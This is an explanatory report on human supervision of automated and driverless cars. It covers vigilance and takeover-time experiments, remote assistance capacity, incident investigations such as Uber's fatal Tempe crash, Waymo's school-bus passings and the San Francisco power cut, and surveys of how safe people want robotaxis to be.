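Crash statistics also leave out blocked roads, because a stopped car appears in them only if something hits it. Streetsblog USA criticizes the IIHS study for this omission and mentions Waymo cars that blocked emergency vehicles, passed school buses or parked in bicycle lanes. Many of the rules in California's SB 1246 deal with such failures, so a low crash rate is a weak argument against those rules.

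Streetsblog also objects that robotaxis add traffic by driving around empty. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to grow by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased. But that threshold depends on which journeys the cars replace. If robotaxis crash 80 per cent less often per mile than human drivers, they could drive up to five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced without adding crashes. If their passengers would otherwise have taken a train, every robotaxi mile adds some risk.

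Finally, Waymo's cars achieved their record with help from remote staff. A journey counts as driverless even if remote assistants helped the car on the way. Waymo says that remote assistance has helped it expand safely, and that an independent audit found its programme in line with industry practice. The crash figures do not show how often this advice prevented or contributed to a collision. They are good evidence for relying on Waymo's cars and remote staff together on the streets where they work, but they do not show how the cars would perform without the staff, or whether a person watching from the driver's seat would make them safer.

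## Experiments on people who supervise automated driving

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines. More recently, they have put thousands of drivers into simulators, and some onto test tracks, to see whether they take control of an automated car in time. These experiments are relevant to reliance because they measure how often a person corrects a machine's error before it does harm.

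Many experiments on people who supervise automated driving test an idea from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators. An operator then had to watch a machine that seldom failed and take over when it did. Bainbridge argued that the better the machine works, the less prepared the operator will be to take over.

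Part of the reason is that manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a novice again, overshooting a setting and correcting back and forth instead of changing it smoothly. Something has usually gone wrong by the time operators take over, so the job then needs more skill than normal.

The operator also lacks a feel for the situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to see what the process was doing before they took control. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this. It is also odd for a company to install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work.

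Bainbridge made her case mostly by argument. The processes she described often change over minutes, while a car can go from safe to crashed in two seconds. That leaves a human supervisor less time to intervene, but most adults already know how to drive.

### Attention that fades and attention that goes elsewhere

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small, regular jumps. Occasionally it made a double jump, and they had to press a key. In a two-hour session, they missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, with little change after that. Psychologists call this decline in performance the vigilance decrement.

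Bainbridge concluded from such work that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's results are less absolute, because his watchers still caught nearly three signals in four at the end. But missing one in four would be a poor record for someone whose job was to prevent collisions. The figures do not carry over directly to driving, because a road is more interesting to watch than a blank dial.

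Automation complacency has a different cause. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to carry out two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system noticed far fewer of its failures than those with the variable one. When watching the gauges was their only task, people were good at noticing failures with either system.

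So the people in that experiment could see the failures but had learned to focus on other things. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

Most people will check a machine less if checking takes effort and rarely reveals a problem. This is arguably reasonable when the machine almost never fails, but a single missed failure may kill someone. In automated cars, drivers often turn their attention to a phone.

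### How long a takeover takes

Researchers can measure a driver's inattention by how long the driver takes to resume control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from the alert, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 mean times from these experiments averaged 2.72 seconds. A car travels about 36 metres in that time at 30 miles per hour, and about 85 metres at 70.

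The experiments' mean response times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. The slowest mean came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Drivers responded faster when a collision was near, though several of the experiments found that hurried drivers also braked or steered too violently.

In experiments that directly compared drivers with and without a handheld device such as a phone, those holding one took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take back control. In the few that tested it, drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert ones, and drivers alerted by sound or vibration responded 1.41 seconds faster than those given a purely visual alert.

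People also responded one second faster the second time they had to take over. The overall average response time therefore looks optimistic, because in 92 of the 129 experiments the same people went through more than one condition and knew what to expect by the later trials. A driver on an ordinary commute might go months without a takeover and then need to make one without warning.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that crashes come from the slowest responses, which an average hides. Some participants never responded, so the average leaves them out. Only five of the experiments used a real car. The results are a good guide to what slows drivers down, but a designer who allowed 2.72 seconds for a takeover would leave a large share of drivers too little time.

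### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Drivers react quickly only if they realise they need to. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 106 Volvo Cars employees on a Swedish test track. Each sat in the driver's seat of a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at about 43 miles per hour. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead swerved round an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable copy of a car. The driver then had about three seconds before reaching it. The obstacle had been briefly visible from a bend 14 seconds before.

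The first 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise, and their car stopped by itself. Six steered away from the obstacle, but only one before the automatic braking began. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch during the drive, one of them for almost 40 seconds. One person was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 people had better preparation and a car that would not brake for the obstacle. If they looked away too long, they got a message to watch the road.

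| People | Preparation | Reminders | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits | Watch the road | 5 |
| 30 | 30 minutes of training with videos | Watch the road | 7 |
| 30 | 30 minutes of training with videos | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

The reminders kept people's eyes on the road and, where asked, their hands on the wheel. But 21 of the 76, or 28 per cent, still hit the obstacle. Sixty of the 76 had been told in training that the car would not detect objects in the road. Holding the wheel did not help either, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

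In interviews, most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it would not act. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in it at 6.2, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Half an hour of faultless driving seems to have influenced them more than the classroom instruction did.

Attention still mattered somewhat. Among the 60 drivers with the most training, 38 per cent of those who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who didn't. People may also have been less careful because they knew they were in a test, with staff in the back of the car. Two of those who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene. Nobody drove the same route by hand, so we can't know from this experiment how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation.

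*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a more recent simulator study, does include that comparison. It presented drivers with hazards such as a pedestrian approaching the road, in daylight and after dark. When the car was steering, drivers began to respond significantly later and had less time left before a collision. Drivers in manual control mostly acted before the hazard had fully developed, for example as the pedestrian neared the kerb.

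Drivers can also make errors when a car offers more than one level of automation. Novakazi, in *Mind Over Matter* (2025), tested 16 people on a public highway in a car that appeared to switch between Level 2, which the driver must supervise constantly, and Level 3, which doesn't need constant supervision. Some people failed to do what the current mode required, did something it ruled out, or mistook one mode for the other. They made these errors with both displays tested, largely because of what they already believed such a car could do. The sample is too small to show how common the errors are, but the results suggest, like Volvo's, that a clearer display will not be enough to prevent them.

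### Watching and driving from a distance

A remote driver faces the same difficulties as a person in the car, and also sees the road with a delay. If the video takes a fifth of a second to arrive and the braking command takes a tenth of a second to return, a car at 30 miles per hour travels four metres during those delays, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

In a 1988 simulator experiment, Frank, Casali and Wierwille found that people controlled the vehicle less well when the picture was delayed by just 170 or 340 milliseconds. Studies of remote-controlled arms in the 1960s had already shown that people cope with longer delays by making a small movement, waiting to see its effect, and then making another. This is safe when a car is moving slowly around a fallen branch, but doesn't work at speed in traffic.

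Remote staff must also understand what is going on before they can help. Psychologists call this situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with the help of a computer system that later failed. Those who had lost track of the situation then took longer to decide for themselves. People who had kept more control while the system was working lost less awareness. The task was closer to a remote assistant's work than steering is, because participants were choosing between options.

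An assistant who switches from one stranded car to another hasn't seen what led up to the problem. The plant operators Bainbridge described gave themselves at least a quarter of an hour to catch up, but an assistant may have only a few seconds. The task is easier when the car has already stopped, but a stopped car is less likely to need urgent help to avoid a crash.

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle "fan-out". They calculate it by dividing the time a machine can work alone by the time a person must spend on it, then adding one. If a car needs 30 seconds of help after every 10 minutes alone, one person can handle at most 21 cars. At Waymo's figure of about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, each car must drive alone for 42 times as long as it spends receiving help. Real limits are lower because two cars may need help at once.

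The formula fits assistants who answer requests. The limit for continuous supervision is much lower. If someone looks at each car's video for two seconds in turn, each car is out of sight for eight seconds at a time with five cars, and for 84 seconds with 43. A collision could begin and end unseen in either gap. California's legislative staff cited a finding that people supervised best with five to seven vehicles, which may therefore indicate how busy a supervisor should be but does not show that the supervisor can substitute for a driver.

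### When a supervisor helps: a worked illustration

The experiments show that supervisors miss some of a machine's errors, but a supervisor who catches half of them is still useful. Supervisors become harmful only if they cause more crashes than they prevent, which can happen because a person who can correct a machine can also interrupt it when it is right.

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* includes accounts from drivers who accidentally switched off their car's automation while trying to show that their hands were on the wheel. Other drivers could take over for good reason and then steer too sharply.

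Suppose a car makes *m* errors per million miles that would each cause a crash if nobody intervened. A supervisor catches a share *c* of them but causes *f* new crashes over the same distance. The crash rate is *m* without a supervisor and *m*(1 − *c*) + *f* with one. The supervisor makes the car safer only if *cm* is greater than *f*. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Car | Machine errors per million miles | Share caught | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused by supervisor | Crash rate with supervisor |
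|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 100 | 80% | 80 | 1 | 21 |
| Later test car | 10 | 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Very reliable car | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 1.7 |

The supervisor cuts the prototype's crash rate by almost four-fifths but raises the most reliable car's from 1 to 1.7. In the table, the supervisor catches a smaller share of errors as the cars become more reliable, because of complacency. Even without complacency, supervision would increase crashes in the most reliable car, because a supervisor who still caught 80 per cent of its errors would prevent 0.8 crashes and cause 1.

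This result depends most on the assumption that *f* stays the same as the car improves. *f* would stay the same if people caused crashes mainly through accidental or mistaken interventions during ordinary driving. But people who trust a car more may interfere with it less. If a supervisor intervened only when the machine had made an error, the supervisor would both prevent and cause fewer crashes as the car improved, and would still help no matter how good the car became.

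All crashes also count equally in the illustration. If each crash the supervisor prevented in the very reliable car would have been five times as harmful as each one they caused, the harm prevented would count as 1.5 and the supervisor would be worth having. This could well be the case, because an unnecessary stop on a city street tends to dent a bumper, while a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill them.

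The share of errors that supervisors catch also depends on which errors remain as the machine improves. These may occur in situations that would baffle anyone, in which case the share caught will fall. Or the machine may keep making a few mistakes that any attentive person would spot at once, such as driving towards a flooded underpass. Nobody can work this out for a particular car without records of both its errors and its supervisor's, and companies seldom publish both.

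### Ways to keep a supervisor useful

The drivers in most takeover experiments were ordinary motorists or company staff with at most half an hour of training. A company that employs supervisors can choose and train them, limit their hours and watch how they work. Bainbridge's recommendations kept the operator but added a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice in a simulator, together with automatic alarms so that nobody has to watch for rare faults unaided.

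There is some support for regularly giving people manual control. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as an established way to prevent complacency and presents a computer model that reproduces the effect. A safety driver could drive part of each shift by hand. The company would have to accept human crash rates during those miles, so the practice makes more sense in a prototype than in a car that already drives better than people do.

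Attention tracking can help keep supervisors watching the road. In Volvo's experiments, more than a third of the first group looked away for over eight seconds, and nobody in the second group did once they had reminders. A company can also use the data to take an inattentive supervisor off the road. But the tracking cameras cannot show whether someone looking at an obstacle expects the car to avoid it.

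A display that shows what the car has detected might help a supervisor decide when to intervene. According to NASA slides on automation failures, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, but making the machine's workings visible may reduce those problems. For example, if a screen marks every object the car has recognised and leaves a rubbish bag unmarked, the supervisor has a reason to brake. This would help only if the supervisor had time to look at both the screen and the road.

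A second person could also watch the screen. If two supervisors each missed 30 per cent of errors and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 9 per cent. But two people who have watched the same car drive well for months will tend to trust it in the same situations. Parasuraman and Manzey found that over-reliance on automated advice affects teams as well as individuals. Giving the two people different jobs should help more than asking both to watch the road. Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

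De Winter and others have tested a more radical change, in which the human drives and the machine supervises. In a simulator experiment with 91 people, some supervised an automated car, while others drove themselves and an eye tracker could trigger automated control if they became distracted. This arrangement leaves the tedious monitoring to the machine and could suit privately owned cars, but it would not help a robotaxi company that wants to operate without a driver in the car.

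Remote assistance avoids the most difficult part of supervision because the assistant can take time to decide. Bainbridge distinguished failures that an operator can think about for several minutes from those that unfold in seconds, which she thought only an automatic response could handle. A car stopped before a confusing road closure is mostly a problem of the slower kind, and the automated driving system can still brake for a cyclist the assistant has overlooked. But remote assistance cannot catch an error that the car does not detect, because the car will not request help.

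### What test drivers have prevented

Trained safety drivers seem to react faster than the people in most experiments. In 2016, Vinayak Dixit and colleagues analysed reports that companies had filed with California and found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to resume control when the automation disengaged. These times were self-reported, and some drivers may have been expecting trouble. Early test cars also failed often enough to keep their drivers alert. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in plants with frequent alarms, where operators got regular practice.

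The best evidence that these drivers prevented crashes comes from Waymo's 2020 paper on its testing around Phoenix. The company's cars covered about 6.1 million miles, nearly all with a trained driver at the wheel, and had 18 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not taken over when they did, and found another 29 contacts.

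If the simulations were right, the drivers prevented 29 contacts, about three in every five. Even if they had caused all 18 of the real contacts, they would still have prevented more than they caused. But the result depends on Waymo's assumptions about how its car and everyone nearby would have behaved. Many of the contacts, real and simulated, were minor.

Those cars were less capable than the ones Waymo runs now, so a monitor in a current Waymo car would have much less to prevent. Waymo's figures to June 2026 include roughly 183 injury crashes. Of these, 88 were rear-end collisions, and a monitor could probably do little about most of them. The other 95 amount to 0.35 per million miles. If a monitor could prevent half of those 95, which is a generous guess given the test-track results, that would be one injury crash prevented every 5.7 million miles.

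The monitor could easily lose that benefit by driving. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's cars. A monitor who drove no better than those drivers would cause more injury crashes than they prevented if they drove more than about 6 per cent of the distance. A careful professional could drive more than that before doing net harm, and one who took over only in real emergencies could drive further still.

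## Incidents in which the human in the loop failed, helped or could not be reached

Waymo's own simulations indicated that its early test drivers prevented more contacts than they could have caused. Uber also put trained monitors in its test cars, but one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data, video of the monitor and her phone records. Investigators used these to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash in the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

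### A monitor who looked away

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The Uber car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at close to the 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. Rafaela Vasquez, who was monitoring the car, had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
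| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Software detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Steering round is no longer possible; software suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
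| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road.

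Uber had also limited the car's braking. To avoid violent stops for false alarms, the software waited a second after detecting an emergency before braking, and it didn't alert the monitor at the start of that second. It then braked hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely while staying within Uber's limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Police found that the car could brake much harder than Uber allowed. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, with a fifth of a second for the brakes to engage, would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to about 15.

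The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably a little optimistic.

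With those protections gone, only Vasquez could prevent the crash. She was streaming a television programme on her phone, and Tempe police concluded that she was watching it, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which monitors logged events, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

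Uber could have discovered the problem earlier, because a camera was already recording its monitors. But managers rarely checked the footage, and Vasquez had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of monitors and lack of measures against automation complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. After the crash, Uber went back to crews of two and began monitoring their attention in real time.

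Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

A driver may have only seconds to react even when the car gives a warning. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 kilometres per hour on a motorway in Anhui province, China, with a Level 2 system steering, when it reached roadworks. According to the manufacturer's timeline, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, still at about 97 kilometres per hour. Three people died. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' pooled experiments took an average of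 2.72 seconds to begin responding.

### A remote assistant who gave the wrong answer

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. The school district counted at least 19 cases, according to School Bus Fleet. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025. In December, Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, but the cars continued to pass stopped buses.

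The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later cases, in which a person made the mistake. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

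The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind did the same, and nobody crashed.

The car had behaved correctly until the agent replied. It might otherwise have waited until the bus left, though Waymo's software had passed other buses and might eventually have passed this one. The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No", what the camera images showed or how long the agent took. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a human driver would not necessarily have done better.

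The obvious remedy is to require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. Waiting does little harm when the car has already stopped, while a wrong answer could kill a child. But the second agent might repeat the first one's mistake, as can happen with two monitors in one car.

Waymo's software recall suggests that its software was at fault in at least some of the other passings. The account doesn't establish that remote assistants caused them. Federal investigators have since begun looking at another passing, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

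### Collisions too fast for remote help

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her too. Cruise says this second impact was unavoidable and that the car then misclassified it as a side collision. The car pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath.

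The car began to move almost immediately, without waiting for a remote assistant to assess the situation. Even at 5 miles per hour, it would have covered 20 feet in less than three seconds. In that time, someone watching live video would have had to understand what had happened, decide to stop the car and send the command. The car moved to clear the road, which is usually right after a minor collision, but after hitting a person it should have stayed still until somebody had checked where the person was.

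The remote staff could still have told others what they knew. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors, could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw, according to Fortune (2024). There is evidence that the team's contractors knew of the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's own crisis team had to work it out early the next morning.

Some Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next day but did not tell the colleagues who briefed regulators, who learned of it while showing the video to officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024), citing the law firm's findings, reports that Cruise intended to play the full video in each meeting but that connection problems sometimes prevented this. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud in the meetings.

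California's DMV claimed that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and had not disclosed that the car moved after the impact, according to software engineer and writer Luu's condensed version of the law firm's report. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

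An empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, stopped almost immediately and stayed where it was. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue outside her school and hurried across the road. The Waymo, travelling in the other direction at 17 miles per hour, braked but struck her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

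No remote assistant could have prevented this crash either. But an agent in Novi helped by calling 911, which the car could not do, and by directing the car to the kerb only after the girl was clear. The car waited there for the police.

Waymo argues that a human driver would have done worse. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), it says its car hit the girl at less than 6 miles per hour, and it cites its own peer-reviewed model, in which a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14. The NTSB has not published an impact speed of its own. The comparison also covers only what a driver would do once the girl appeared, and a careful driver might have slowed further on seeing a queue of parents outside a school. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond a 15-mile-per-hour zone, and NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars behave near schools at drop-off times.

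### The power cut as a queue

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. Cars stood in junctions and traffic lanes until Waymo suspended the service.

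City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, instead refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably mistaking stoppages for cars, since one car could stop several times. With 7,000 signals crossed successfully, there appears to have been roughly one long stoppage for every four or five successful crossings.

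A simple model with invented numbers shows how long cars might wait once a team staffed for normal days falls behind. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can give 40 answers a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait for a free assistant.

Then the signals fail. Each moving car reaches a dark signal every two minutes and requests confirmation at one in five. With all 800 cars moving, the team receives 80 requests a minute, twice what it can answer.

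The backlog eventually levels off because waiting cars send no new requests. If *S* cars have stopped, the remaining 800 − *S* send (800 − *S*)/10 requests a minute. That equals the team's 40 answers a minute when *S* is 400. The average wait is then the number of stopped cars divided by the number released each minute, which is 400/40, or ten minutes. Queueing theorists call this relationship Little's law.

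| Situation | Answers the team can give per minute | Cars stopped | Average time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 40 | About 7 | 30 seconds |
| Power cut | 40 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Power cut with 30 assistants | 60 | 200 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Power cut, with each answer taking a minute | 20 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| Power cut, with cars asking at one signal in 20 | 40 | About 10 | 30 seconds |

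Adding 50% more assistants cuts the wait by two-thirds. But if answers take twice as long, the wait triples. Answers could easily take that long in a real power cut, because an assistant needs longer to interpret a junction full of stationary traffic.

The model still treats each car as independent, but Stanford CIS points out that photographs from that night show some robotaxis blocking others. An assistant might therefore have answered a car correctly without freeing it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks also failed in the outage. Extra staff would not have helped a car that had lost its connection, and Waymo's account does not separate such cars from those waiting in the queue.

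Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The model's results partly support this view. Waymo could have kept more staff on call, or taken cars off the road before the requests exceeded what the team could handle. But the software determined how often the cars sent requests, and changing that rate has the largest effect in the table.

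Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and that it is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks. The risk depends on how often assistants stopped a car from pulling out in front of someone, rather than confirming what it was about to do, and Waymo has not published that figure. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, drew a different lesson in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

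### When someone has to move the car

People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times during the power cut. First responders removed at least two of the cars themselves, according to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

The rush of requests also made Waymo slower to answer its telephone line for first responders, at the time when they most needed to reach a human. In one case, the city waited almost an hour for a response. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and accepted that the city relied too heavily on first responders to clear the company's cars, but it would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

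Remote staff can help even less when a car has no power. Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded around San Francisco's Presidio after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area. The mayor complained to the state that immobile cars had blocked streets and trapped shuttle buses.

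A line of Waymos also waited behind a disabled one instead of driving round it. Human drivers further back slowly realised that the line wasn't moving and overtook it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and said its roadside team had worked quickly to clear the cars. A remote assistant could perhaps have guided the waiting cars past, but somebody had to go and collect the disabled one.

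In March 2026, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance responding to a shooting, and a police officer got in and drove the car away (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). AI Directory, a less reliable source, says the delay lasted about two minutes and that officials have sometimes needed longer than that to reach Waymo's remote staff. If so, the officer was probably right not to wait for them.

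In a July letter to developers of driverless vehicles, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) described a clear pattern of vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare. He told companies to focus on fixing the problem and to present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month.

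The letter names no company and gives no dates or number of cases, though Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo as its real target. The letter is therefore good evidence that the regulator is concerned, but weak evidence of how common the problem is. Morrison doesn't mention remote assistants or technicians. He expects the vehicles to recognise an emergency and keep out of the way, which would spare firefighters a phone call. California's rules on answering calls and sending technicians cover cars that fail to do this.

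### Help that nobody records

Investigators open a case when something has gone wrong. If a remote assistant notices a flooded street and reroutes a car, there is no crash to investigate and probably no public record that anyone helped. Case reports are therefore better evidence of how human help can fail than of how often it works.

The NTSB's preliminary account of the wrong answer in Austin doesn't include how many questions assistants were asked, so we can't tell from it whether such errors are rare. If Waymo's reported 70 or so assistants each answered one question a minute, they would give about 100,000 answers a day, and a single wrong one in a school year would be a very good record. But if cars seldom asked about buses and assistants often got those questions wrong, the same case would point to a serious problem.

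Even a complete count of assistants' answers would not show how many collisions they prevented, because many of the answers may have made no difference. An assistant who tells a car to wait prevents a collision only if the car would otherwise have moved and hit something. A company could estimate how often this happens by recording what the car would have done without an answer and simulating the result, much as Waymo did for its test drivers in Phoenix. The estimate would be no more certain than Waymo's, but it would include successes as well as failures.

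One company's results might not apply to another. Senator Edward Markey investigated remote assistance across the industry and found that companies' policies, standards and staff qualifications varied widely. In a March 2026 letter, he urged NHTSA to investigate as well (Markey, 2026). The regulator could ask for records of requests and answers that companies have not yet released.

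## How people judge machine drivers: experiments and surveys

Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in February how they would feel about riding in a driverless car. Seven per cent said extremely or very comfortable, 16 per cent said somewhat comfortable, and 71 per cent said not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. Waymo was by then reporting that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

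Some of those people probably don't know the crash record. Others may not believe it, since most of the figures come from the company, or may want something from a driver that a crash rate doesn't measure. Psychologists have tried to find out which of these reasons apply, mostly by asking people about short written scenarios. The cars in these scenarios are imaginary, so the answers need checking against how people behave around real ones.

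### How safe a driverless car has to be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) tried to find the level of risk people would accept by having them rate specific risks rather than name a level themselves. They showed 499 people in China a series of risks, from one road death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million. About half judged these risks for human drivers, and the rest for a future in which self-driving cars did the driving. Participants rated each risk as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

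More people accepted a risk when it meant fewer deaths. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers, then compared the risks that the same share of each group would accept. Half of the people judging human drivers accepted about 2.1 deaths a year per million people, while half of those judging self-driving cars accepted 0.5. By this measure, people wanted self-driving cars to be about four times as safe as human drivers.

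In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and also calculated ratios for less serious harm. The table gives the average ratio over a range of acceptance rates.

| Harm | Times as safe as human drivers, China | Times as safe as human drivers, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
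| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

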